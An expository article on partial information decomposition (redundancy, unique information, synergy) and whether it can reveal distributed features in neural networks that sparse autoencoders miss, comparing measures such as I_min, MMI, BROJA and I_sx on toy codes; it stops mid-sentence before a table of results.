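# Partial information decomposition as a way to find distributed features in neural networks

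## Distributed features, sparse autoencoders and mutual information

Partial information decomposition (PID) is a framework in information theory for dividing the information that several variables carry about another variable. Some of it may be available from any one of the variables (redundant information), some from only one of them (unique information), and some only from several of them together (synergistic information, or synergy). *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced the framework and included an example from neuroscience, where the variables are the responses of nerve cells and the information concerns a stimulus. Researchers now also apply PID to artificial neural networks. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes using it to give loose talk of "synergy" inside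 language models a measurable meaning. PID is appealing partly because networks often encode a property of their input across many units, in a way that inspecting single units will not reveal.

### Units, features and distributed codes

An artificial neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of the resulting list is a neuron, and its value for a given input is the neuron's activation. A layer of 512 neurons turns every input into a point in a 512-dimensional activation space. Most language models are transformers. They process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and alternate layers of neurons with sets of attention heads, which bring information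 from earlier tokens to the current one.

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as "this text is in French" or "this image contains a dog's snout". Nobody has a precise definition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three without committing to any. Some neurons represent a single feature, but others, usually called polysemantic, respond to a mix of unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

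A distributed feature is a property of the input that a network encodes across several units, so that no single unit carries all of it. The term "distributed representation" is older and looser, and Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguishes two ideas within it using an example with four colours and four shapes. A purely local code has sixteen neurons, one for each combination. A compositional code has eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a green square activates two of them. This code spreads the object over two neurons, but each feature still has its own neuron. A dense code needs only four neurons, since four on-off units have sixteen patterns, and it assigns a different pattern to each coloured shape. In this code no single neuron represents "green", and in general no weighted sum of the neurons picks out the green objects either.

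A feature can also become distributed trivially, through rotation. If two features each sit on their own neuron and the code is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. The features remain orthogonal, and rotating back returns each to its own neuron. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to warn that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition.

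### Superposition

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A space of *m* dimensions can hold at most *m* directions at right angles to each other, so if every feature gets its own direction in activation space, some of the directions must overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the features whose directions overlap with it, which is called interference.

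Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in very small networks. They generated artificial features and trained a network to compress them into fewer dimensions, then reconstruct them through a ReLU. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features, at right angles, when all five were always active. It stored extra features along overlapping directions when each feature was usually zero.

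Shi and colleagues work through an example that shows why rarity matters. Features A, B and C have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, so the inner product of any two directions is −1/2. If only A is active, with strength *t*, then measuring the activation along the three directions gives *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, which recovers all three feature values exactly from two dimensions. If all three features are active at equal strength, however, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when nothing is active. No decoder can tell these two cases apart, so the code works only if such collisions are rare.

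*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation* (2026) proves that the number of features stored this way can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if later layers must read out each feature with a weighted sum.

### The sparse autoencoder

If the features outnumber the neurons, a method that returns at most one direction per neuron, such as principal component analysis, has too few directions to go round. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that learns a longer list of directions, called a dictionary, from the activations of the network under study. Write *h* for the activation vector. The SAE computes

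$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c .$$

The vector *z* has one entry for each direction in the dictionary, and the columns of the matrix *D* are the directions themselves. The reconstruction *ĥ* is thus a weighted sum of dictionary directions plus a constant. Training adjusts *U*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

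The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values in *z*, which pushes most entries of *z* to zero. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the *K* largest entries for each input. Each dictionary entry, together with its activation, is called a latent. Shi and colleagues avoid the word "feature" here because whether the latents match the network's features is still to be determined.

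Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, using activations from 8 billion data points and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. They deliberately chose this rather weak method because stronger algorithms for the same problem might find features that the network itself cannot access.

The method depends on two working assumptions, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) expresses in one formula, *f*(*x*) = *Az*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the network's representation of input *x*, *A* is a fixed matrix, and *z*(*x*) has at most *K* nonzero entries.

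One assumption is that features add linearly, meaning that when several are active, the activation vector is the sum of their separate contributions. Each feature can still be a complicated function of the input, as a feature that detects French is. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, object that a sum cannot distinguish "star" and "coffee" occurring together from "Starbucks". A standard SAE has to use a separate latent for the compound, and nothing then connects that latent to its parts. Claflin (2025), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that networks encode how features combine as well as which features are present.

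The other assumption is that few features are active at once. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that the text on the internet spans a huge number of concepts, but a single sentence contains very few. Without sparsity, the problem would have no unique answer, because the SAE infers a long vector from a short one. An SAE returns a dictionary whether or not the assumptions hold, so a good reconstruction is only weak evidence for them.

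### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory offers a way to ask what a group of neurons encodes without either assumption. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable *S*, measured in bits:

$$H(S) = \sum_s p(s) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(s)} .$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits. The conditional entropy *H*(*S*|*R*) is the uncertainty about *S* that remains, on average, once *R* is known. Mutual information is the difference,

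$$I(S;R) = H(S) - H(S|R),$$

that is, how many bits knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about the other. It is zero exactly when the two are independent.

*Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann, 2014) gives an example with three visual neurons and four equally likely images: a blank screen, a short bar on the left, a short bar on the right, and a long bar covering both places. The entropy of the image is 2 bits. Neurons 1 and 2 both respond to the left side, and neuron 3 responds to the right. If neuron 1 fires, the image is either the left bar or the long bar. If it doesn't fire, the image is either the blank screen or the right bar. Either way 1 bit of uncertainty is left, so the neuron carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit about the image. Neurons 2 and 3 also carry 1 bit each, but all three together carry only 2 bits, because neuron 2 carries the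 same information as neuron 1.

Mutual information depends only on how often the values occur together, not on directions, sums or sparsity, so it detects a relation between neurons and a property of the input whatever form the relation takes. But it is a single number, which doesn't show how the information is distributed among the neurons.

### Copy and exclusive-or

Two small examples show what is missing. Each has two binary neurons, *R*₁ and *R*₂, and a binary target *S*, the variable that the information is about, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the copy case, both neurons always equal the target. In the exclusive-or (XOR) case, the neurons are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the target is 1 when exactly one neuron is 1.

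In the copy example, either neuron alone determines the target, so the pair adds no information. In the XOR example, knowing that *R*₁ is on leaves the target as uncertain as before, because the target still depends on *R*₂. Each neuron alone carries 0 bits about the target, while the two together carry 1 bit.

| Case | *I*(*S*;*R*₁) | *I*(*S*;*R*₂) | *I*(*S*;*R*₁,*R*₂) | Joint minus sum of singles |
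|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons copy the target | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Target is the XOR of the neurons | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The last column has a simple meaning. Suppose, with Williams and Beer, that the information in a single neuron consists of a redundant part and a part unique to that neuron, and that the pair adds a synergistic part:

$$\begin{aligned}
I(S;R_1) &= \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1,\\
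I(S;R_2) &= \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_2,\\
I(S;R_1,R_2) &= \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1 + \mathrm{Un}_2 + \mathrm{Syn}.
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting the upper two lines from the bottom one cancels the unique parts and leaves Syn − Red. So the copy case has 1 bit of redundancy and no synergy, and XOR has 1 bit of synergy and no redundancy.

This difference was in use long before PID, under the names interaction information and co-information, and neuroscientists used it to measure synergy. It measures synergy poorly when redundancy is also present. Williams and Beer give a distribution with half a bit of each, for which the difference is zero.

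A slightly larger example shows the ambiguity. Let the target consist of two independent fair bits, *A* and *B*. In the first network, neuron 1 carries *A* and neuron 2 carries *B*. In the second, each neuron can take four values. Neuron 1 holds *A* and a random bit *X*, and neuron 2 holds *A* and the XOR of *X* with *B*. In both networks, each neuron has 1 bit of mutual information with the target, and the pair has 2 bits. But in the first network, nothing is shared and nothing needs combining, in the ordinary sense of those words. In the second, *A* is available from either neuron and *B* only from both. Shannon's quantities cannot distinguish the two networks. As Riedl and Rosas put it, there are three equations and four unknowns, so something has to be added to determine the parts.

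### Synergy and the sparse dictionary

The XOR of two neurons is a distributed feature in the strictest sense, but it is not a direction in activation space, because the two patterns for which it equals 1 sit at opposite corners of a square. An SAE with two latents can reconstruct both neurons perfectly by giving one latent to each, and then neither latent represents the XOR. Cases like this make synergy look like a promising way to detect distributed features. Another motivation is the more general hunch that high-level information in neural networks ought to be synergistic, which *Defining Unique, Redundant, and Synergistic Quantum Information* (2026) repeats while conceding that it is vague.

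The match is loose in both directions. If the same SAE has a third latent, the sparsity penalty favours one latent for each of the three patterns in which some neuron is on, because the penalty for "both on" is then √2 instead of 2. The XOR is then the sum of the two latents for exactly one neuron being on. So a wide enough dictionary can capture a feature even when the neurons carry information about it synergistically.

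Superposition, conversely, need not produce synergy. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, if A lies along the axis of unit 1 and exactly one feature is active at strength 1, each with probability 1/3, then unit 2's activation is 0 for A, 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C. Unit 2 alone therefore identifies the active feature, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Unit 1 separates A from the other two, which gives about 0.92 bits, but unit 2 already provides all of that information. The synergy is zero even though three features share two dimensions.

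Synergy and absence from a sparse dictionary are therefore separate properties, and whether they tend to occur together in trained networks is an empirical question. Whether measures of this kind can point to representations that a sparse dictionary does not recover depends first on how one defines the missing fourth quantity.

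## How information about a target is split among several neurons

The equations for two neurons have a solution as soon as one of the four unknowns has a value. Williams and Beer chose redundancy. They added to Shannon's theory a redundancy measure, a formula written *I*<sub>∩</sub> for the number of bits about the target that different neurons have in common. If Red stands for its value, the rest follows by subtraction:

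$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Un}_1 &= I(S;R_1) - \mathrm{Red},\\
\mathrm{Un}_2 &= I(S;R_2) - \mathrm{Red},\\
\mathrm{Syn} &= I(S;R_1,R_2) - I(S;R_1) - I(S;R_2) + \mathrm{Red}.
\end{aligned}$$

If one measure gives a redundancy 0.1 bits higher than another does, it also gives a synergy 0.1 bits higher and makes each unique part 0.1 bits lower. Jansma, Mediano and Rosas (2024) note in *The Fast Möbius Transform* that a decomposition can equally well start from a formula for unique information or for synergy.

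Williams and Beer give an example in which the target has three equally likely values, 0, 1 and 2. Neuron 1 is on only for the value 2, neuron 2 is on only for the value 1, and both are off for 0. Each neuron carries 0.92 bits about the target, and the pair carries all log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Their measure gives 0.58 bits of redundancy, which they explain as the ability of either neuron to reduce three possibilities to two. Each neuron also has a third of a bit of unique information, since only neuron 1 shows whether the value is 2 and only neuron 2 shows whether it is 1. The last third of a bit is synergy, because both neurons are needed to establish that the value is 0.

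The split depends on how redundancy is measured. The equations allow any redundancy from 0.25 to 0.92 bits. A lower value would make the synergy negative, and a higher one would make the unique parts negative. Across this range, the code's synergy rises from zero to 0.67 bits.

The parts also depend on which variable is the target. In the same example, the target's value completely determines the state of neuron 1. If neuron 1 becomes the target, with the old target and neuron 2 as the sources, the synergy is zero because the old target alone resolves all uncertainty about neuron 1. Synergy about a class label therefore doesn't imply synergy about another variable in the same network.

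### Three neurons

With three neurons, the same piece of information can be both redundant and synergistic. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down et al., 2026) compares synergy to sending an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. Neither letter reveals the message without the other. If a third letter contains the message in plain text, the message is available from letter 3 alone or from letters 1 and 2 together. This is written as {1,2}{3}, where each pair of braces encloses one group that is sufficient.

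The label lists only the smallest sufficient groups. If neuron 3 provides some information, then neurons 1 and 3 together provide it too, so the label omits {1,3}. A collection of groups in which no group contains another is called an antichain. Each antichain labels one atom, which is one of the non-overlapping parts of the information.

Gutknecht, Wibral and Makkeh (2020), in *Bits and Pieces*, reach the same atoms by a route that is easier to picture. For each possible group of neurons, ask whether a given piece of information is part of what the group provides. The answers have to obey three rules: an empty group provides nothing, all the neurons together provide everything, and adding a neuron to a group never takes information away. Each pattern of answers that obeys the rules is an atom. For {1,2}{3} the answer is "no" for neuron 1 alone and neuron 2 alone, and "yes" for the other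 five groups. Three neurons allow 18 patterns, which fall into eight kinds:

| Example | Where the information is available | Atoms of this kind | Smallest sufficient group |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}{2}{3} | Any single neuron | 1 | 1 |
| {1}{2} | Neuron 1 or neuron 2, but not neuron 3 | 3 | 1 |
| {1,2}{3} | Neuron 3, or neurons 1 and 2 together | 3 | 1 |
| {1} | Neuron 1, and no group without it | 3 | 1 |
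| {1,2}{1,3}{2,3} | Any two neurons, but no single one | 1 | 2 |
| {1,2}{1,3} | Neuron 1 together with either of the others | 3 | 2 |
| {1,2} | Neurons 1 and 2 together, and no group that lacks either | 3 | 2 |
| {1,2,3} | All three neurons together | 1 | 3 |

The mixed atoms have natural interpretations, though they can sound artificial. *What should a neuron aim for?* (2024) applies the scheme to an artificial neuron with feedforward, context and lateral inputs. One atom is the information that the feedforward input provides and that the context and lateral inputs also provide, but only in combination. If the context input only confirmed what the feedforward input already contains, that information would belong to different atoms.

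The atom {1,2}{1,3}{2,3} is useful in cryptography. Gutknecht and colleagues mention secret sharing, where several people hold parts of a secret and only certain combinations of them can recover it. For a neural example, let the target *S* be 0, 1 or 2, let *X* be a random number from the same set, and let the three neurons hold *X*, *X* + *S* and *X* + 2*S*, all modulo 3. Each neuron alone gives no information about *S*, but any two determine it, so *S* can still be recovered after one neuron is deleted. The information is therefore both synergistic and robust, although Riedl and Rosas associate robustness with redundancy and synergy with efficiency, which is a reasonable rule of thumb for two neurons.

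With three neurons, simple differences of mutual informations no longer show whether synergy or redundancy dominates. Interaction information, an older quantity that equals synergy minus redundancy for two neurons, can be extended to three. Williams and Beer calculated it for a target that is the parity of three independent binary neurons (1 if an odd number of them are on) and for a target that all three neurons copy. The interaction information is +1 bit in both cases, even though the parity code is maximally synergistic and the copies are maximally redundant. This happens because the three-neuron quantity adds the atoms {1,2,3} and {1}{2}{3} and subtracts most of the mixed ones.

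### The redundancy lattice

Three neurons have seven mutual informations with the target: three for single neurons, three for pairs and one for the whole set. These give seven equations for 18 unknown atoms, so 11 more are needed. Gutknecht and colleagues point out that there are exactly 11 redundancies between different groups, such as the redundancy between neuron 3 and the pair of neurons 1 and 2. A redundancy measure that applies to groups as well as single neurons therefore supplies the missing equations. Mutual information fits the same scheme because it is the redundancy of a group with itself.

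A redundancy is usually a sum of several atoms. The redundancy between neurons 1 and 2, for example, includes what they share with neuron 3 and what they share only with each other. To keep track of which atoms go into which redundancy, Williams and Beer put the antichains in order. Antichain α lies below antichain β, or is equal to it, if every group in β contains some group in α:

$$\alpha \preceq \beta \iff \text{for every } B \in \beta \text{ there is an } A \in \alpha \text{ with } A \subseteq B .$$

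As Liardi and colleagues put it more plainly, if α lies below β, any group in β is enough to recover the information in α. For example, if β = {1,2}{3}, the antichain {1}{3} lies below β because {1,2} contains {1} and {3} contains {3}. So do {2}{3} and {1}{2}{3}, for the same reason. But {1}{2} does not, because {3} contains neither neuron 1 nor neuron 2, and information that those two neurons share may be missing from neuron 3.

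The resulting structure is the redundancy lattice. Its bottom element is {1}{2}{3}, the information that every neuron has, and its top element is {1,2,3}. Some antichains are not comparable. For example, neither {1} nor {2} lies below the other, so the lattice branches instead of forming a single sequence.

### From redundancies to atoms

Each redundancy is the sum of the atoms at or below its place in the lattice. With Π for the size of an atom,

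$$I_\cap(S;\alpha) = \sum_{\beta \preceq \alpha} \Pi(S;\beta),
\qquad
\Pi(S;\alpha) = I_\cap(S;\alpha) - \sum_{\beta \prec \alpha} \Pi(S;\beta).$$

The right-hand equation is Möbius inversion. It recovers the atoms from the redundancies on the lattice, just as subtracting each running total from the next recovers the numbers in a list. The calculation starts at the bottom, where the redundancy is itself an atom, and works upwards.

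This exercise adds a third neuron to the earlier network, in which two neurons encode independent fair bits *A* and *B*. Neuron 1 holds *A* and a random bit *X*, neuron 2 holds *A* and the XOR of *X* with *B*, and the new neuron 3 holds both *A* and *B*. The target is the pair (*A*, *B*). How large is the atom {1,2}{3}?

Both neuron 3 and the pair of neurons 1 and 2 reveal the whole target, so *I*<sub>∩</sub> for {1,2}{3} is 2 bits. Neurons 1 and 3 share only *A*, which is 1 bit. The same goes for neurons 2 and 3, and for all three neurons. (Williams and Beer's measure gives these values too.) Inversion then proceeds as follows:

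$$\begin{aligned}
\Pi(\{1\}\{2\}\{3\}) &= 1,\\
\Pi(\{1\}\{3\}) &= 1 - 1 = 0,\\
\Pi(\{2\}\{3\}) &= 1 - 1 = 0,\\
\Pi(\{1,2\}\{3\}) &= 2 - 0 - 0 - 1 = 1 .
\end{aligned}$$

The single bit in {1}{2}{3} is *A*, and the single bit in {1,2}{3} is *B*, available from neuron 3 or from the other two together. If we write the atom {1,2}{3} in terms of redundancies only, it is

$$I_\cap(\{1,2\}\{3\}) - I_\cap(\{1\}\{3\}) - I_\cap(\{2\}\{3\}) + I_\cap(\{1\}\{2\}\{3\}) = 2 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 1 .$$

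The last term is needed because the two subtractions remove *A* twice. Jansma and colleagues found a closed formula for the coefficients in such expressions. The coefficients are always +1, −1 or 0.

Inversion gives exactly one solution for any measure, but it does not guarantee that the atoms are not negative. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) stresses this point. The atom {1,2}{3} would be negative if a measure made the two redundancies subtracted in the last expression too large. Williams and Beer proved that their measure never produces negative atoms.

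### Degree of synergy and representational complexity

Even 18 numbers are awkward to interpret, and the number of atoms grows extremely fast with more neurons. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) condenses these values into one, the average number of neurons one has to read together to obtain a piece of information about the target.

Their starting point is the degree of synergy of an atom, the size of the smallest group that gives access to it:

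$$m(\alpha) = \min_{A \in \alpha} |A| .$$

The atom {1}{4}{2,3} has degree 1, because neuron 1 or neuron 4 is enough. The atom {1,2}{3,4,5} has degree 2. Representational complexity, *C*, is the average degree, with each atom weighted by its share of the information:

$$C = \frac{1}{I(S;R_1,\dots,R_n)} \sum_\alpha \Pi(S;\alpha)\, m(\alpha) .$$

*C* is 1 if single neurons provide all the information about the target, and it equals the number of neurons if all of them are needed to get any of that information. *C* is undefined if the neurons carry no information about the target.

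In the network with *A* and *B*, both atoms have degree 1, so *C* = 1, even though neurons 1 and 2 hold *B* synergistically. Removing neuron 3 leaves one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, and *C* rises to (1 × 1 + 1 × 2)/2 = 1.5. A low *C* therefore does not rule out synergistic coding, because another neuron can make the same information available from fewer neurons. A high *C* for a few neurons may only mean that the selection leaves out such a neuron.

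*C* is also an average, and Ehrlich and colleagues warn against reading it as a worst case. A layer with *C* = 1.5 may contain a class that takes five neurons to recognise.

### Toy encodings

Ehrlich and colleagues calculated *C* for six small codes. In each code, all target values are equally likely. Most of the neurons are binary, but those in the XOR and parity codes have eight activation levels, and the target in these two codes depends on which neurons are above a threshold. The capacity column gives the most information the neurons could hold.

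| Code | Information about the target | Capacity of the neurons | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 values, one-hot, 4 binary neurons | 2 bits | 4 bits | 1 |
| 4 values, two binary digits, each in 2 neurons | 2 bits | 4 bits | 1.21 |
| 16 values, binary code, 4 binary neurons | 4 bits | 4 bits | 1.67 |
| 16 values, one-hot, 16 binary neurons | 4 bits | 16 bits | 1 |
| XOR of 2 eight-level neurons | 1 bit | 6 bits | 1.89 |
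| Parity of 3 eight-level neurons | 1 bit | 9 bits | 2.83 |

A one-hot code has one neuron for each value, and only that neuron is on when the value occurs. The neuron that is on identifies the value by itself, and Ehrlich and colleagues prove that *C* is exactly 1 for any number of values. With four values, however, a neuron picked in advance carries only 0.81 of the 2 bits, because it is off most of the time and then only rules out its own value.

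The two codes for sixteen values both carry 4 bits. The one-hot code uses sixteen neurons and has *C* = 1, while the other uses four neurons and has *C* = 1.67. Ehrlich and colleagues conclude that the closer a code comes to the capacity of its neurons, the more information must be in atoms of higher synergy. Wibral and colleagues had argued similarly that a system should repeat information to be reliable, but has to use all combinations of states to reach maximum capacity, which makes the code synergistic.

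I think the toy codes support this less firmly than they seem to, because each neuron in the packed code holds one binary digit that is independent of the others.

One could count every digit as unique to its neuron, which satisfies all the mutual-information equations and gives *C* = 1. Ehrlich and colleagues instead use a measure based on the possibilities that several observations jointly exclude. Under this measure, about 2.19 of the 4 bits are available from single neurons, 1.10 require two neurons, 0.54 require three and 0.17 require all four, which gives *C* = 1.67. The value of *C* therefore depends on the measure as well as the code.

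The code with duplicated digits shows the same dependence in a simpler form. It uses only half the capacity, and each digit can be read from either of two neurons, yet *C* is 1.21. The measure gives 0.42 bits of redundancy between the two digits, although they are independent, so the synergy must also be 0.42 bits for the terms to add up to the total. Williams and Beer's measure gives 1 bit of redundancy, which makes *C* 1.5, and if the redundancy is zero, *C* is 1. Researchers disagree about which of these answers is right.

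The XOR and parity codes are the clearest examples of high complexity, and their complexity doesn't come from a shortage of capacity. When two neurons that could hold six bits encode a single bit with an XOR code, *C* is still close to its maximum of 2. For the parity of three neurons, it is close to 3. Information in a network can therefore be hard to read even when the network encodes very little of it.

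The gap between 1.89 and 2 is again due to the measure. Suppose one learns only that neuron 1 or neuron 2 has its actual level, but not which. In an XOR code, this makes the true target value slightly less likely than before, so the redundancy is negative, at about −0.1 bits if all levels are equally likely. *C* is then 1.90, slightly above the published figure. The effect is much larger for binary neurons, where the redundancy is −0.58 bits and *C* is only 1.42, even though neither neuron alone carries any information. Williams and Beer's measure gives *C* = 2 in both cases. Values of *C* are therefore comparable only if they come from the same measure and from neurons with the same number of levels.

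### Neurons read and neurons active

*C* concerns how many neurons one has to read to tell target values apart, and Ehrlich and colleagues describe it as a measure of how sparse the information is. This can be confused with the activation sparsity that a sparse autoencoder aims for, which concerns how many units are active for a given input. The two differ because a neuron that is off can be as informative as one that is on.

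*C* can be 1 whether or not the activations are sparse. In a one-hot code for four values, one neuron in four is active and *C* is 1. Inverting every neuron leaves three of the four active, so the activations are no longer sparse, but *C* is still 1 because relabelling a neuron's states does not change the information it carries. *C* is also 1 when a hundred neurons copy the same binary target, with all hundred active half the time.

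Unlike activation sparsity, *C* also always refers to a target. Activity unrelated to the class label counts towards activation sparsity but adds nothing to *C* for that label. *C* also depends on which variables count as the neurons. Replacing two neurons by their sum and difference keeps all the information in the layer, but it can change how much of that information a single neuron provides, and therefore *C*.

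## Competing definitions of redundancy and where they disagree

Representational complexity changed with the redundancy measure even in very small codes. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 such measures since 2010, with no agreement on which is best. The number grew because early critics kept Williams and Beer's lattice but rejected their formula for redundancy. The critics proposed further properties that a formula should have, usually called axioms, and designed new formulas to satisfy them. Some of the axioms turned out to contradict each other, so no formula can satisfy them all.

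Liardi and colleagues checked the 19 measures against about twenty properties. Only three hold for every measure: a single neuron's redundancy with itself is its mutual information with the target, the order of the neurons makes no difference, and relabelling a variable's values makes no difference. The BROJA measure, explained below, satisfies the most properties (16), and a measure by Ince satisfies the fewest (5). A measure that satisfies more properties is not necessarily better, because many properties imply one another and researchers dispute whether some are desirable.

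### Four formulas

Williams and Beer's own measure, *I*<sub>min</sub>, treats each target value separately. It starts from the specific information of a neuron about a value *s*, which is how much the neuron's responses raise the probability of *s*, on average and on a logarithmic scale, when *s* is the actual value:

$$I(S{=}s;R_i) = \sum_r p(r|s)\,\log_2\frac{p(s|r)}{p(s)} .$$

The redundancy is the smallest specific information among the neurons, averaged over the target values:

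$$I_\cap^{\min} = \sum_s p(s)\,\min_i I(S{=}s;R_i) .$$

The rationale for taking the minimum is that every neuron provides at least that much information about whichever target value occurs. But the minimum compares only amounts. Harder and colleagues objected that two neurons can each provide one bit about a target value without providing the same bit, and most later criticism repeats this point. Bertschinger and colleagues also found that adding detail to the target can lower the redundancy, even though there is then more to know.

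Minimum mutual information (MMI) is simpler still. It takes the minimum only once, over the neurons' total information:

$$I_\cap^{\mathrm{MMI}} = \min_i I(S;R_i) .$$

Barrett introduced minimum mutual information (MMI) redundancy into PID for jointly Gaussian variables. It defines redundancy as the smallest mutual information between any single source and the target. It became popular because computing it only requires estimating mutual information. It has the same defect as *I*<sub>min</sub> in a stronger form. With two neurons, the less informative one never has any unique information, and everything it adds to what the other provides counts as synergy.

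BROJA is named after the initials of Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay. Griffith and Koch proposed the same measure independently. It uses decision theory to define unique information. In each decision problem, a person sees only one neuron and must choose an action whose reward depends on the target. Neuron 1 has no unique information if a person who sees neuron 2 can do at least as well in every such problem. Blackwell proved that this is true exactly when one can imitate neuron 1's responses to the target by adding noise to neuron 2's.

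Whether such an imitation is possible depends only on how each neuron by itself relates to the target. BROJA therefore considers the set Δ of all joint distributions *Q* that keep the actual distribution of each neuron with the target, but may change how the neurons relate to each other:

$$I_\cap^{\mathrm{BROJA}} = \max_{Q\in\Delta}\,\bigl[I_Q(S;R_1)+I_Q(S;R_2)-I_Q(S;R_1,R_2)\bigr] .$$

The two single-neuron terms are the same for every *Q*, so the maximum occurs at the *Q* for which the pair carries the least information about the target. Synergy is the information the actual pair carries beyond that minimum.

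BROJA works only for two sources, though each source can be a group of neurons. Critics also argue that it overstates redundancy, because the neurons may be more strongly correlated in the chosen *Q* than they really are. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) gives an example in which two neurons copy a target bit and each is wrong 10% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they are identical, and the 0.53 bits they carry about the target are all redundant. If their errors are independent, BROJA still gives 0.53 bits of redundancy, because each neuron's own relation to the target is unchanged. The pair now carries 0.74 bits, and BROJA counts the extra 0.21 bits as synergy. One could equally count 0.32 bits as redundant and 0.21 bits as unique to each neuron, with no synergy. *I*<sub>min</sub> and MMI agree with BROJA in this example, so all three measures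 count the benefit of averaging two noisy neurons as synergy.

The shared-exclusions measure, *I*<sub>sx</sub>, by Makkeh and colleagues, is the one that Ehrlich and colleagues used for representational complexity. Suppose that on some occasion neuron 1 has the value *r*₁ and neuron 2 has the value *r*₂. A person who sees only neuron 1 can be sure that "neuron 1 is at *r*₁ or neuron 2 is at *r*₂" is true. So can a person who sees only neuron 2. The redundancy is the average effect of this common knowledge on the probability of the actual target value:

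$$I_\cap^{\mathrm{sx}} = \sum_{s,r_1,r_2} p(s,r_1,r_2)\,\log_2\frac{p(s\,|\,R_1{=}r_1 \text{ or } R_2{=}r_2)}{p(s)} .$$

The formula works for any number of neurons or groups of neurons. In Liardi and colleagues' comparison, it is the only measure for more than two sources that is differentiable everywhere, which makes it convenient for training a network on PID quantities. Its main defect is that it can produce negative atoms.

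### Other approaches

Several measures are modeled on set intersection. The intersection is the largest set contained in all the others, so these measures look for the most informative variable "contained" in every neuron. Griffith and colleagues first required this variable to be exactly computable from each neuron. That is too strict for noisy neurons, because the redundancy is zero whenever every combination of the neurons' values has nonzero probability. Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, requires only that the variable is no more useful than any of the neurons in Blackwell's sense. This version works for any number of neurons but produces negative atoms on the redundancy lattice.

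James and colleagues use maximum-entropy models, which reproduce chosen relations between the variables and are otherwise as random as possible. They define a neuron's unique information as the smallest change caused by adding the relation between the neuron and the target to such a model. Their measure, *I*<sub>dep</sub>, works only for two sources. Like *I*<sub>sx</sub>, the measures of Ince and of Finn and Lizier evaluate individual occasions and can be negative. Other measures draw on geometry or causal inference.

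A measure by Mages and colleagues deserves more attention for binary features. It keeps all atoms non-negative for any number of neurons, and it gives the same values as BROJA for two neurons and a binary target.

### The two-bit copy

Much of the dispute concerns one example, in which two neurons hold independent fair bits and the target is the pair of bits. Each neuron carries 1 bit about the target, and together they carry 2. This is the first of the two networks that Shannon's quantities could not distinguish.

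Each neuron raises the probability of the actual target value from 1/4 to 1/2, which is 1 bit of information. This holds for every target value, so the minimum used by *I*<sub>min</sub> is always 1 bit. That bit is redundant and neither neuron has unique information, so the remaining bit must be synergy. MMI gives the same result because the neurons have equal mutual information with the target.

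BROJA gives no redundancy. The target's value determines the values of both neurons, so the set Δ contains only the actual distribution, and the redundancy is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. Each neuron has 1 bit of unique information, and there is no synergy.

For *I*<sub>sx</sub>, suppose both neurons are at 0. The information they share is that at least one of them is at 0. This excludes only the target value (1,1) and raises the probability of (0,0) from 1/4 to 1/3. The redundancy is therefore log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits. Each neuron has 0.585 bits of unique information, and 0.415 bits are synergistic.

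Harder and colleagues thought it obvious that two independent neurons share no information about a target that consists of both their values. They turned this intuition into the identity property, which requires the redundancy of any two neurons about such a target to equal the mutual information between the neurons. Ince later proposed a weaker version, which requires only that the redundancy be zero when the neurons are independent. BROJA has both properties, and *I*<sub>min</sub>, MMI and *I*<sub>sx</sub> have neither.

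The opposing argument renames the four target values A, B, C and D, so the target no longer looks like a pair. If its value is A, neuron 1 rules out C and D, and neuron 2 rules out B and D. Both neurons rule out D, so they have that information in common. Liardi and colleagues trace the disagreement to whether people consider how the target was produced. Those who think of it as a copy of two separate things expect no redundancy, while those who look only at the probabilities have no reason to expect that.

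The intuition of Harder and colleagues seems the better guide for finding distributed features, because anyone can read either bit from its own neuron alone. Reporting synergy in this code would wrongly indicate a distributed feature.

A useful measure should also separate this code from the other network in that earlier comparison, in which bit *A* is available from either neuron and bit *B* only from both. The measures give these values, in bits:

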